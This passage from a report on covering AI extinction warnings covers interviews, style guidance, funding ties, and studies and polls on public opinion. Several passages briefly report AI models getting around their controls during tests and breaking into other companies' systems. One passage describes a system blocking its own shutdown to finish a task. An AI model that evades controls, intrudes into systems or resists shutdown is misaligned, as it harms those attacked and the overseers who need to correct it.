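A system that beats the best human at each task might still lose to eight billion people working together, but a system as far beyond us as we are beyond ants would not. The definition is also Bourgon's account of what he hears when the companies talk, and he said it was similar to his own, so a reporter who wants to know what OpenAI means by the word still has to ask OpenAI.

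Greenberg later asked whether a superintelligence would "literally" give someone the power to control the world, or whether that was "a crazy exaggeration". Bourgon claimed that its owner would "in principle, probably have a decisive advantage" over everyone else. This is a weaker claim than saying the owner would control the world. It also assumes that a person could control a superintelligence, a question Bourgon had explicitly set aside a few minutes earlier.

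An objection can clarify a claim as well as a question can. Greenberg pointed out that the smartest people don't run the world, so perhaps intelligence doesn't get you very far. Bourgon answered that by "intelligence" he means more than book smarts, and includes skills such as persuasion. This told listeners who had been picturing a brilliant mathematician that the warning was also about something that could persuade people. The wider definition makes the warning easier to understand but harder to argue with, because almost any useful ability now counts as intelligence.

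Greenberg was a sympathetic interviewer and sometimes supplied the arguments himself. He compared a superintelligence's owner to an army with guns facing an army with swords, and suggested that frightening regulators would be a strange way to build a business. Bourgon agreed both times. A journalist who quotes the interview should check who made each argument, since agreeing with a friendly host takes much less thought than making the argument.

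### Rohin Shah on outcomes short of extinction

An older written exchange shows how much a percentage can change when someone asks what it refers to. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had given a figure of 90 percent in an interview, and a reader of the transcript asked him what it meant. The reader offered several precise versions of the claim, and Shah chose the best one. He was 90 percent confident that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by "adversarially optimizing against humans", even if longtermists did nothing more to prevent it. He was referring to a conflict in which an AI tries to achieve one thing and people want another.

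The reader then asked about disasters that don't cause extinction, such as AI corrupting people's values or freezing them permanently. Shah said he mostly wanted to "punt" on this, because the answer depended on what people's "actual" values are. He would put the chance above 90 percent under some definitions and at about zero under others.

When the reader asked him to confirm the zero, Shah wrote "Oh, whoops". He had been estimating how likely such a disaster was *without* a conflict between AI and people. He agreed that a conflict could also end terribly without extinction. He wasn't sure how likely that was, but said that to be consistent he had to put it at 10 percent or less. Even this limit doesn't quite follow, because the version of the claim he had chosen was about extinction, so the remaining 10 percent doesn't limit how likely other disasters are.

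An article that described Shah as 90 percent sure AI would not cause a catastrophe would therefore have been wrong, even though he gave the number himself. He explained that he had been talking to three people, with no plan to publish, and had later asked for a note in the transcript saying how narrow his subject was. Reporters who find a striking number in a talk among specialists should expect similar unstated limits and call the speaker.

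Shah also warned readers not to take the number too seriously. He might have said 80 or 95 percent at another time of day, though he doubted he would have said 70 or 99. His number was far from the philosopher Will MacAskill's, but when they talked they found they agreed about most things except how to combine them into an estimate. He expected to agree with MacAskill more than with a random safety researcher who also said 90 percent. Two people with the same p(doom) may agree on little else, so it is worth asking each of them for their reasons.

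The reader's best question was about what might change Shah's mind. The reader recommended two articles on how groups of people can reason their way into disaster, and asked Shah to explain why if they didn't persuade him. Shah read and broadly accepted them, but still leaned towards thinking things would go well if everyone had a helpful AI assistant. He argued that people learn from their mistakes, and that the pressures described in the articles have existed for a long time without destroying us. The exception he found most plausible was that AI might speed up change until people can't adapt fast enough. A journalist can investigate this, for example by asking whether regulators and courts are falling behind.

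### Questions to ask any speaker

The exchanges suggest five types of question. They work on a sceptic as well as on somebody who is worried.

| Question | A way to ask it | What it would clarify in these exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Who is included? | "If digital minds replaced everyone, would humanity have survived?" | Whether Thiel's "yes" was about our species or about any successors |
| What would physically happen? | "What would the AI do, and how would people die?" | Whether Bourgon's "decisive advantage" would come from weapons, persuasion or something else |
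| By when? | "Do you mean by 2036, or ever?" | Shah's 90 percent, which had no deadline |
| Under what conditions? | "Does that assume nobody slows down or passes a law?" | How much Shah's estimate would change if people did more to prevent a disaster |
| What would change your mind? | "What could happen in the next two years that would make you less worried, or more?" | What Shah would need to see before he expected people to fail to adapt |

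Asking the questions one at a time avoids another "Um, yeah". The reporter should ask an open question before suggesting any answers, because a speaker who hears "do you mean extinction?" may just say yes. The reporter can then write out the full claim and ask the speaker whether it is right. This worked with Shah, who found it easier to choose between exact sentences than to produce one.

A sceptic who has "zero concerns" should have to explain what they think has zero chance of happening, and whether they mean in the next ten years or ever. Sceptics should also be able to name a result that would worry them.

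If a reporter presses too hard, a speaker who has never thought about a date may make one up to be helpful, and it will then appear in the headline. It is fine to print "She would not give a date." The questions also establish only what a speaker is claiming. A precise claim can still be false, and checking it takes other sources.

### What the AP Stylebook tells reporters

The Associated Press (AP) publishes a stylebook that many newsrooms follow. Meir, in *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*, announced its first guidance on covering AI, with ten key terms, in August 2023. The Independent carried a prediction from the AP that it would have to update the guidance every three months. Several of its rules, as they appear in the Associated Press' *AI*, a topical guide, affect stories about extinction:

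- Avoid language that attributes human characteristics to AI systems, and don't call them "he" or "she".
- Remember that the people who build these systems have biases and aims of their own.
- When someone makes a claim about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or beats people at a wide variety of tasks, "consider the source and their motivations".
- Beware of "so-called breakthroughs".

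The 2026 edition of the AP Stylebook added an entry on AI agents, systems designed to act autonomously for a person or institution. According to *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* (Roush, 2026), reporters who use the term should explain what the agent is for.

In September 2026 the AP restated its main rule more bluntly on X: "Artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want or understand." Landymore (2026), in *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown*, collected the angry replies. Alan Rozenshtein of Anthropic doubted that a style book should make such confident metaphysical claims. Dean Ball of OpenAI thought AIs obviously think, and argued that any definition of "think" must be flawed if it excludes something that can solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics by itself. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, said people routinely use mental language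 without meaning it literally.

All three work for companies that might benefit if the public thinks of their products as minds. Shevlin's point is still good, because chess commentators have long said that a program "wants" to trade queens, and nobody takes this to mean that it has feelings.

The AP combines writing advice with a claim about what machines are, and a reporter can follow the advice without accepting the claim. Verbs such as "want" hide the part of the extinction argument that most needs explaining. "The AI will want to survive" makes the system sound like a frightened animal. "A system trained to finish a task may block a shutdown, because it cannot finish the task once it is off" makes the same argument without attributing feelings to the system, and a reader can see where to disagree.

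The rule has also started a dispute over the phrase "going rogue". In Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’*, Anika Collier Navaroli defended the AP and repeated its advice to describe what a system does, how well it performs, who made it and whom it might affect. She compared the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face to a child in her family who figured out how to get onto a hotel's Wi-Fi. She wrote that the child had not escaped containment, but had good pattern recognition and "a ton of motivation".

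The comparison is funny but doesn't quite support her. A parent would pay attention precisely because of the child's motivation, which the AP says AI lacks. Navaroli makes a stronger point when she says that this kind of language draws attention away from the people responsible. A reporter can avoid the word "rogue" and name the company by writing "OpenAI's models got around their controls during a test and broke into another company's systems."

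Davis, in *AI needs a new vocabulary*, worries that human terms can exaggerate the threat. Mechanical terms can also understate it, as when Anthropic first attributed most of its models' break-ins to "operational failures". No style guide would object to that phrase, but it told readers very little.

### Eighteen pitfalls and seven questions

*A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) is meant for reporters who exaggerate what AI products can do. *Eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism* explains that the list is based on more than 50 stories from *The New York Times*, CNN, the *Financial Times*, TechCrunch and VentureBeat. A slide in CASW's *Researcher encourages journalists to understand varied risks posed by uses of AI* lists the most frequent pitfalls, including attributing agency to AI, using pictures of robots, using hyperbole, and leaving out a product's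 limitations.

Some of the pitfalls Kapoor and Narayanan list apply directly to warnings about extinction. One is misreporting what a study found. For example, a *New York Times* article cited a study as evidence for machine learning in schools, although the study never mentions machine learning. Another is printing a performance figure such as "90% accuracy" without explaining how it was measured, and most reported p(doom)s have the same problem. Kapoor and Narayanan also object when reporters label critics "skeptics" instead of engaging with their arguments, an objection that applies equally to the label "doomers".

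Other parts of the list are out of date. The first pitfall it warns against is describing AI systems as acting independently of human supervision, or implying that they soon may. That was sensible advice about grading software in 2022, but in 2026 companies sell agents designed to act autonomously, and the AP tells reporters how to write about them. A reporter who followed the advice literally could not report the Hugging Face break-in.

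Kapoor and Narayanan also call it a fallacy to describe AI as an inscrutable black box, because that description lets developers avoid responsibility for their choices. But one of the main reasons for the warning is that developers have a limited ability to predict what their systems will do. A reporter can mention that limitation and still ask why the company released the system.

Torres lists seven questions that every journalist should be able to answer, ideally "off the top of their heads", before covering the race to build superintelligence, claims that superintelligence could kill us, calls to slow AI research down, or the need for more safety research. The first is what TESCREAL means and how it relates to the race. The second is what people mean by an existential risk.

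These questions are for the reporter to study, and they come with model answers. Torres's answer defines existential risk as "any event that would prevent us from establishing a cosmic posthuman utopia". This is an interpretation of Bostrom's definition, which mentions extinction and the loss of potential but not utopia. Torres also writes that every major company in the race came directly out of the TESCREAL movement, and that profit became a significant motive only after ChatGPT's release. Many people at those companies would dispute this. The questions are useful, but a journalist should put them to the source and print the source's answer, with Torres's beside it if there is room.

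The guidance conflicts in other places too. In the Reuters Institute's *Focus on the humans, not the robots* (2023), Garance Burke, who led work on the AP's AI chapter, said coverage should get away from an "esoteric debate" about whether AI is good or bad. She recommended asking how systems work, where people use them, how well they perform, who makes money and who might be harmed. Her questions suit existing products, but they would give a reporter little to say about the warning of superintelligence, which has no users or performance record. A reporter who asked only Torres's questions would learn a lot about transhumanism but might never find out whether current models can get past a company's controls.

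**Apparently no one has published a test of whether any of this guidance works.** Kapoor and Narayanan found faults in existing stories, which suggests that the faults are real but not that a checklist prevents them. *Reporting Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook for teaching journalists, reprints their list, so teachers evidently find it useful. Researchers could test the guidance without much difficulty by giving two groups of reporters the same interview and background material, giving one group a checklist as well, and then asking readers of the finished stories what the speaker had claimed.

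### Jobs, shares, friends and donors

In Princeton CITP's *CITP researcher Sayash Kapoor has advice for journalists covering AI*, AI researcher Abeba Birhane complains that reporters tend to repeat whatever a model's producer tells them. Reporters usually guard against this by checking a source's interests, which for stories about AI requires knowing more than who employs the source.

Employees often own shares or options, and former employees may keep them. A reporter should ask which companies a source has a stake in and when the source can sell it. As the case of Jacob Coxon showed, someone can give up shares in one AI company and still own part of another. Reporters should also ask academics about their financial ties, because many of them consult for companies or accept their money for research. They should ask nonprofits who their main donors are. MIRI doesn't sell AI, so Bourgon has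 no product to promote, but an organisation that exists to warn about superintelligence would have trouble raising money if everyone stopped worrying.

Community ties are harder to ask about. Many people who work on existential risk know one another, so a reporter who quotes three of them may be presenting one shared opinion as three independent ones. Asking "Have you worked with, lived with or taken funding from anyone else I'm quoting?" is awkward, but it can prevent that mistake. Torres sets a good example by volunteering such ties in the article with the seven questions, including ten years in the movement and a past friendship with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people Torres thinks the press quotes too readily.

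Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who wrote the Freethink article about the media's blind spot, says that whenever a story evokes fears of out-of-control AI, reporters should ask who is giving the warning, what frameworks shaped it and who funds their work. She names three donors behind hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk: Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, who has since gone to prison for fraud. She adds that the Future of Life Institute received more than half a billion dollars from a cryptocurrency donation in 2021.

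Her evidence of influence includes a claim by Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, a website popular with people who worry about AI. He wrote in 2024 that ideas from the site had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. Habryka had an obvious reason to make the site sound important. People can also pick up an idea from a website without taking its money or instructions.

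Weiss-Blatt's three questions are good, but she underestimates explanations for the headlines that don't involve a billionaire, several of which come from her own interviews. Matthew Hutson of *The New Yorker* told her that people pay more attention to negative things. Benj Edwards of Ars Technica mentioned a lifetime of films in which AI takes over. She also quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who blames a competitive industry in which shallow stories cost less and attract more readers.

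A different reply, which Bourgon gave to Clearer Thinking, is that basically everyone now running the big AI companies took the danger seriously before they had their present jobs. This counts against the theory that they invented the fear to attract investors, but it doesn't answer Weiss-Blatt, who would ask where they got the idea. However, where an idea came from is a poor guide to whether it is true, and Hinton and Bengio made their names outside both of the movements she describes.

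She also holds people who warn about AI to a stricter standard than people who build it. "While the AI optimists build," she writes, those who warn want to stop them "by any means necessary". Someone who builds AI has at least as much money at stake as someone who warns about it, and a prediction that AI will cure every disease deserves the same three questions.

Torres and Weiss-Blatt both think reporters should name these movements, but for different reasons. Weiss-Blatt thinks this would reveal who is holding the builders back, whereas Torres thinks it would reveal that the builders and many of the people warning about them want the same posthuman future. A reporter who adds a sentence of background should therefore include only facts, such as who funds an organisation, and leave both theories to their proponents.

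### Who pays for the reporting

Journalists have funders as well. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit, pays for fellowships that place reporters in newsrooms, and some of its money has come from philanthropies that also fund work on AI risk. Defenders of such arrangements usually say that donors have no say in the stories and that newsrooms could not otherwise afford a specialist. Even if both claims are true, the money can still affect which subjects get a full-time reporter.

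AI companies also fund newsrooms. *AP Updates Newsroom Standards on AI* (White, 2026), a roundup from one week in October, lists an article in *The Atlantic* about the risks of OpenAI's funding for newsrooms, and another about a deal between CNN and Google. A newspaper that discloses a philanthropist's fellowship at the bottom of a story should also disclose any contract it has with the company the story is about. Readers would want to know who selected the reporter, whether the funder sees stories before publication, and how much of the AI coverage the money pays for.

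### Jasmine Sun among the developers

The journalist Jasmine Sun has spent a long time around the people who build AI, at parties and conferences and in off-the-record interviews of about an hour. In June 2026, she told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi that she asks them what advice they would give a normal 17-year-old who gets Bs at school. Almost everyone said they had no idea, and that there might not be many jobs left.

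The question is clever because it requires no definition of superintelligence and has no approved answer. The speaker also has to give advice about a real teenager instead of a probability, which is harder to do out of habit.

In Sun's most alarming story, a man at a conference workshop said that everyone else was worried about what would happen to humans, but he was more worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, "are still running the show". Another influential person told her he was more interested in what AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than in what would happen to humans next year.

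The man at the workshop was talking about who runs governments and companies, and in the words Sun quotes, he doesn't say he wants anyone to die. Sun understood him to think that superintelligent AIs were more deserving than people, which is a stronger claim. Without his name, other reporters can't use the questions in the table to ask him which he meant. Sun said she didn't think this belief was common in the laboratories.

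In off-the-record interviews, people will admit things that their employers would not let them publish, but readers have to trust the reporter's memory, judgment and choice of sources. Some of Sun's interviewees were friends and acquaintances, so "almost everyone" describes the people she knows. A reporter who depends on invitations may also find it hard to write a story that would stop the invitations.

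She deals with this by talking to every "tribe", including academics, policy people, both political parties and independent experts as well as the companies. When she writes about what AI can do, she says, her editors nearly always ask, "But isn't it just marketing?" She blames the cryptocurrency boom, when reporters heard many grand promises that came to nothing, and thinks their suspicion has become a bias of its own. If groups with different interests agree that AI makes cyber-attacks easier, the claim probably isn't hype. The method helps less with claims about extinction, because the groups disagree and it can only show a reporter where and why they do.

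### From a warning to a publishable sentence

Suppose Lena Orr, a safety researcher at the AI company Northgate (both invented), says on a podcast, "AI could wipe out humanity within ten years." A reporter calls her in December 2026.

| Question or check | What the reporter learns | Change to the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Who is included? | Everyone alive. She doesn't count digital minds as humanity | "Everyone" replaces "humanity" |
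| What would happen? | AI systems that run companies and weapons stop obeying, and people never regain control. In about half of such cases, she thinks, everyone dies | Loss of control becomes the main claim, and extinction a part of it |
| How likely is it? | About 10 percent for loss of control, so about 5 percent for extinction | The numbers replace "could" |
| By when? | The end of 2036 | A date replaces "within ten years" |
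| Under what conditions? | Companies keep racing and governments don't restrict them. Otherwise she would say 2 percent | The condition goes in the same sentence as the number |
| What would change her mind? | She would worry less if outside testers could reliably find hidden goals in a model | This goes later in the story, with a call to someone who does such tests |
| What are her interests? | She owns Northgate shares | The story mentions them when it introduces her |
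| What does an outsider think? | A university researcher with no money from Northgate finds the scenario possible but the date much too early | The disagreement goes directly after the claim |

The reporter can now write:

> Lena Orr, a safety researcher who owns shares in her employer, Northgate, thinks there is a 10 percent chance that people will permanently lose control of AI by the end of 2036 if companies keep racing and governments do not restrict them. She thinks everyone would die in about half of those cases. The numbers are her own judgment, and a university researcher with no funding from Northgate said the date was much too early.

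The headline could be "AI researcher sees 10 percent risk of losing control by 2036 if race continues". It is less exciting than "AI could wipe out humanity", but Orr would recognise it as what she said.

Sources often don't return calls, so reporters have to rely on public statements, which they can report accurately if the statements are specific enough. Evan Hubinger's posts from September 2026 support this sentence: "Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will kill all humans in the next ten years at more than 10 percent, though he says today's models pose little risk." If he declined to explain how this would happen, or to say whether his estimate assumed that nobody slowed down, the next sentence should tell readers that.

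## What experiments and polls show about readers

Critics have argued for years that stories about AI extinction warnings make readers forget about more urgent problems, which would be harmful even if the stories were accurate. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Two political scientists have since tested the idea on readers. Pollsters have also asked the public about extinction in so many ways that a journalist can find a number to support almost any headline.

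### The distraction argument

*Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) repeated the argument in The Intercept six days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk had just joined the calls for a slowdown. Lennard did not want to waste time guessing whether they meant it, and argued that either way, warning of existential risk is "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with the harm that AI already causes. She found the timing suspicious, because people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms.

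The executives had reasons unrelated to data centres to talk about control when they did. They spoke a few days after Coxon's thread and two months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. But Lennard's argument doesn't depend on their motives, because an honest warning could distract people just as well as a cynical one.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, divides the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms into two steps. The first is that such talk has certain effects, such as more hype and investment, and the second is that those effects draw attention away from present harms. Either step could fail. ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear, in which case the fear did not cause the investment. More hype would not necessarily reduce attention to present harms, since a famous technology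 also attracts more critics. The paper does concede that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract from current problems.

### Three experiments on 10,800 people

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the argument that such narratives distract readers from those harms. They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They recruited all participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples for ideology and gender.

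Some participants saw five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with a short opening text. Others saw five about AI's immediate risks or five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. The headlines were based on real ones, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of *The New York Times* so that writing style would not differ between groups.

Participants then rated AI's risks and benefits, mainly on how capable AI is of causing an outcome, how likely the outcome is within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they could not pick a convenient one after seeing the results.

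The extinction headlines made people take extinction more seriously. On a five-point scale, ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm rose by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third, roughly the same as if one reader in four had moved up a point and the rest had not moved. On a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31 points, which could have been due to chance.

If the headlines distracted people, ratings of *immediate* risks should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed.

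| Rating of immediate risks | Study | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
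| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values upwards because anyone who runs dozens of tests will get a few low ones by chance.

Six of the seven changes are increases, including the only one that clearly wasn't due to chance. The distraction argument predicts decreases. A frightening headline about extinction may therefore make people slightly warier of AI in general.

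The exception deserves more attention than it gets in the paper's title. In the second study, people who had read about extinction thought that immediate harms would matter less if they happened, a result that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It did not reappear in the larger third study, but that study could not have detected a very small effect, since its result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4 on a ten-point scale. A simple average of the two studies is a fall of about 0.15 points. If extinction headlines do make present harms seem less significant, the effect on a single reader is probably tiny.

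Hoes and Gilardi claim less in their results section than in their title, concluding only that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction. Participants in their third study rated immediate risks as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read, but rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd if they took "existential" literally.

The experiments measured reactions to five headlines read in one sitting. People might react differently if they read whole articles, or if they read about extinction every day for a month.

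### Readers, newsrooms and legislators

Lennard could accept all these results and keep most of her argument, because she was writing about what powerful people avoid dealing with, while Hoes and Gilardi studied what ordinary people think.

The difference matters because readers can easily worry about more than one risk. Many participants gave high ratings to both extinction and biased software. But a newsroom with one AI reporter has to choose which risks to cover. If she spends this week on Coxon, she isn't investigating the software that decides who gets housing benefit. Her readers may be as willing as before to worry about that software, but they will not hear about it. The experiment could not detect this kind of distraction because the researchers decided what everyone read.

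Legislators also have limited time, so a committee that spends more of its hearings on superintelligence has fewer left for deepfakes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's findings are evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument but leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. It contrasts them with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

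Assuming that institutions *are* distracted would be just as wrong. A researcher could test this by counting a newspaper's stories about present harms in the weeks before and after a big extinction story. The effect on newspapers was probably small for most of the period since ChatGPT's release, because existential risk appeared in less than 3 percent of AI articles up to October 2024 and so could have displaced little other coverage. That may not hold for September 2026. An extinction scare might also increase coverage of present harms, by persuading an editor to hire a second AI reporter who would have time to cover the housing software.

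### Which messages make people want to act

Extinction warnings may not move people to act, which gives campaigners a different reason to doubt them. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to do something, such as sign a petition or contact their representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

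They used maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff), which requires people to choose between messages, unlike ordinary ratings. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages, chosen at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling. Each person saw each message three or four times on average. A message that people pick as most and least compelling equally often scores about zero.

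Jobs scored highest, followed by children, and existential risk scored lowest. In their abstract, Trippenbach and colleagues call existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics", but it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, and last or second to last in most other groups.

These scores are relative, so existential risk could come last because it moves nobody, or because it moves many people slightly less than the other themes do. The scores also depend heavily on the wording of the messages. One line in the mental health theme, about an AI therapist that made a user doubt what was real, scored so badly that it pulled down the theme's average, which would otherwise have been about zero. With only three messages per theme, one clumsy sentence about extinction could have lowered the score for existential risk in the same way.

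The theme of weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, although a weapon made with AI might also kill a great many people, which suggests that people do not simply turn away from talk of mass death. The reason may be that a weapon is easier to picture than a superintelligence. Trippenbach and colleagues offer a more elaborate explanation, that reminders of death make people defensive, but they admit they have no direct experimental evidence of this for AI.

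People in the test only said what would make them act. The focus groups are a reason to be careful with such answers, because participants cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme may therefore be better at getting attention than at getting people to phone a politician.

The researchers have interests here too. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk. One co-author works for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the other for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They say openly that they want public pressure for stronger rules. They also believe AI could cause human extinction, so they had no obvious motive to make that message look weak, and many of their allies would have preferred the opposite result. But they had already argued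 that extinction messages fail before they ran the test, which they presented as confirmation. It would be useful for researchers with no campaign to run to repeat it.

The test took place in October 2025, nearly a year before Coxon's resignation. Trippenbach and colleagues also looked at Google searches up to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the 22-word statement came out but stayed very low, while searches for "AI suicide" jumped after news reports about individual teenagers who had died.

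### An evening at Harvard

People who come to hear the whole argument respond differently. In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35 minutes, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, compares the views of 89 audience members before and after the event.

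The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent, but the mean rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 went up and 6 went down. People chose from seven ranges, and the study treats each range as its midpoint. The median answer moved from the "40 to 60" range to the next one up, and the smallest rise it could show was 20 points.

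Estimates changed most among newcomers. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Ten people are too few to show that experts resist the argument, but it makes sense that people change their minds less about something they have already thought through.

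The audience was not typical. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and before Soares spoke, their median estimate was ten times the 5 percent that AI researchers gave in 2023. Part of that gap may come from the question, which told the audience to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 40 of those who answered the first survey did not answer the second. If some of them left because they were unimpressed, the results from the 89 who remained would make the talk look more persuasive than it was.

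There was also no control group of similar people who did not hear the talk. Opinions rarely move much in an hour on their own, so the talk probably caused most of the change. But some people may have raised their answers to please the speaker, even in an anonymous survey, or because an evening among worried people made worry seem normal. To separate the effect of the argument from that of the occasion, the organisers could have offered more tickets than there were seats, chosen who got in by lottery, and surveyed everyone a month later. The later survey would also have shown whether the change lasted.

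The event does not contradict the message test. At the event, an hour of argument raised the estimates of some people who were already interested. In the message test, a single sentence about extinction had little effect on strangers who were comparing it with sentences about their jobs and children. Kestin and Soares asked people what they believed, but not whether they planned to act on it.

### The same question from 2023 to 2026

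Polls can show change over time only if they repeat the same question. The polling company YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI might bring about "the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, YouGov (2023) found 46 percent very or somewhat concerned in a sample of 20,810 adults. In November, it found 43 percent in a sample of 1,989. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports 36 percent for an almost identical question in a survey of 1,110 adults at the end of 2024.

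Concern was therefore falling while AI was improving quickly. The April poll took place less than two weeks after the pause letter, when AI was getting heavy news coverage, so the 46 percent may have been a temporary peak.

The most recent comparison is from September 2026, the month of the Coxon story. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, from 45 to 44 percent. A national total would also require a figure for moderates, but these figures show that concern now differs by political leaning, which it hardly did in 2023.

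Coxon may not have caused the rise, because the polls were nearly three years apart, and in that time AI models broke into real companies and the heads of the laboratories called for a slowdown. The political gap existed before the resignation. In early 2026, YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, and 46 percent of Democrats were concerned, compared with 37 percent of Republicans. President Trump's opposition to a slowdown may have widened the gap, though no poll has shown this.

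A question about daily life gives a better before-and-after comparison. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March. A month of extinction headlines seems to have barely changed that expectation, although a national poll can't isolate their effect. The result is consistent with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people keep their opinions about immediate harms when they read about extinction.

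### How the wording changes the answer

The polls in the table all asked Americans about AI and the end of humanity, but the results range from 44 to 73 percent.

| What people had to say | When | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI is at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity | 2023 | 44% |
| They are very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | April 2023 | 46% |
| Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | July 2023 | 70% |
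| They are very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | September 2026 | 73% |

YouGov conducted all three of the 2023 polls, so opinion probably did not change much between them. The 70 percent figure comes from the July poll, cited by Kestin and Soares, which asked voters whether they agreed with the 22-word statement. People tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding sentence when someone reads it to them, and they can call something a priority without thinking it likely. Agreement depends on the sample as well as the wording. About 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement in 2024, and 93 percent of Soares's audience agreed with it before the talk.

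Quinnipiac's 73 percent may be so high partly because of the news that month, but the question's wording also raised it, since something that "could potentially threaten" survival does not have to end it. A reporter who cited the 73 percent and YouGov's 46 percent as evidence that fear of extinction had risen sharply would be comparing answers to two different questions.

"Concerned" is a loose word, since parents can be concerned about a plane crash while knowing that it almost certainly won't happen. When YouGov asked about nine ways humanity might end, one in ten people were at least somewhat concerned about all nine, and a quarter thought an alien invasion at least somewhat likely to wipe us out. The 44 percent for AI looks less dramatic beside those results and the 70 percent for nuclear weapons. Ignorance of the technology does not explain the worry, because in the same poll 63 percent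 of people who often used AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 percent of people who never used them.

Two days after Coxon's resignation, YouGov asked people in Britain whether AI "ending all human life" was a realistic or unrealistic prospect (*Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human*, 2026). The outcome is clear, but "realistic" could mean a 1 percent chance to one person and a 50 percent chance to another.

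Headline writers then add their own interpretations. Three articles from the same week in September, probably about the same poll, described the result differently. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of people saw at least a moderate risk. Common Dreams described this as fear in *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Two days later, Landymore's (2026) article was titled *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. Someone who tells a pollster that there is a moderate risk has made a judgment about AI, but might feel calm about it.

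When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing it, 52 percent chose humans and 33 percent chose AI agents. If a story about the 73 percent described only runaway machines, it would leave out the danger that most people found more worrying.

### Belief, worry, priority and action

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. Sixty-four percent said AI was developing too fast, 8 percent said too slowly and about a quarter said the pace was about right (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans said "too fast". About eight in ten adults wanted the government to treat keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think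 artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

None of these results measures belief in extinction. People may think AI is moving too fast because they worry about jobs, electricity bills or their children's homework. "Human control" is just as ambiguous. A safety researcher may take it to mean control over a superintelligence, while a patient may take it to mean that a doctor will check the computer's diagnosis.

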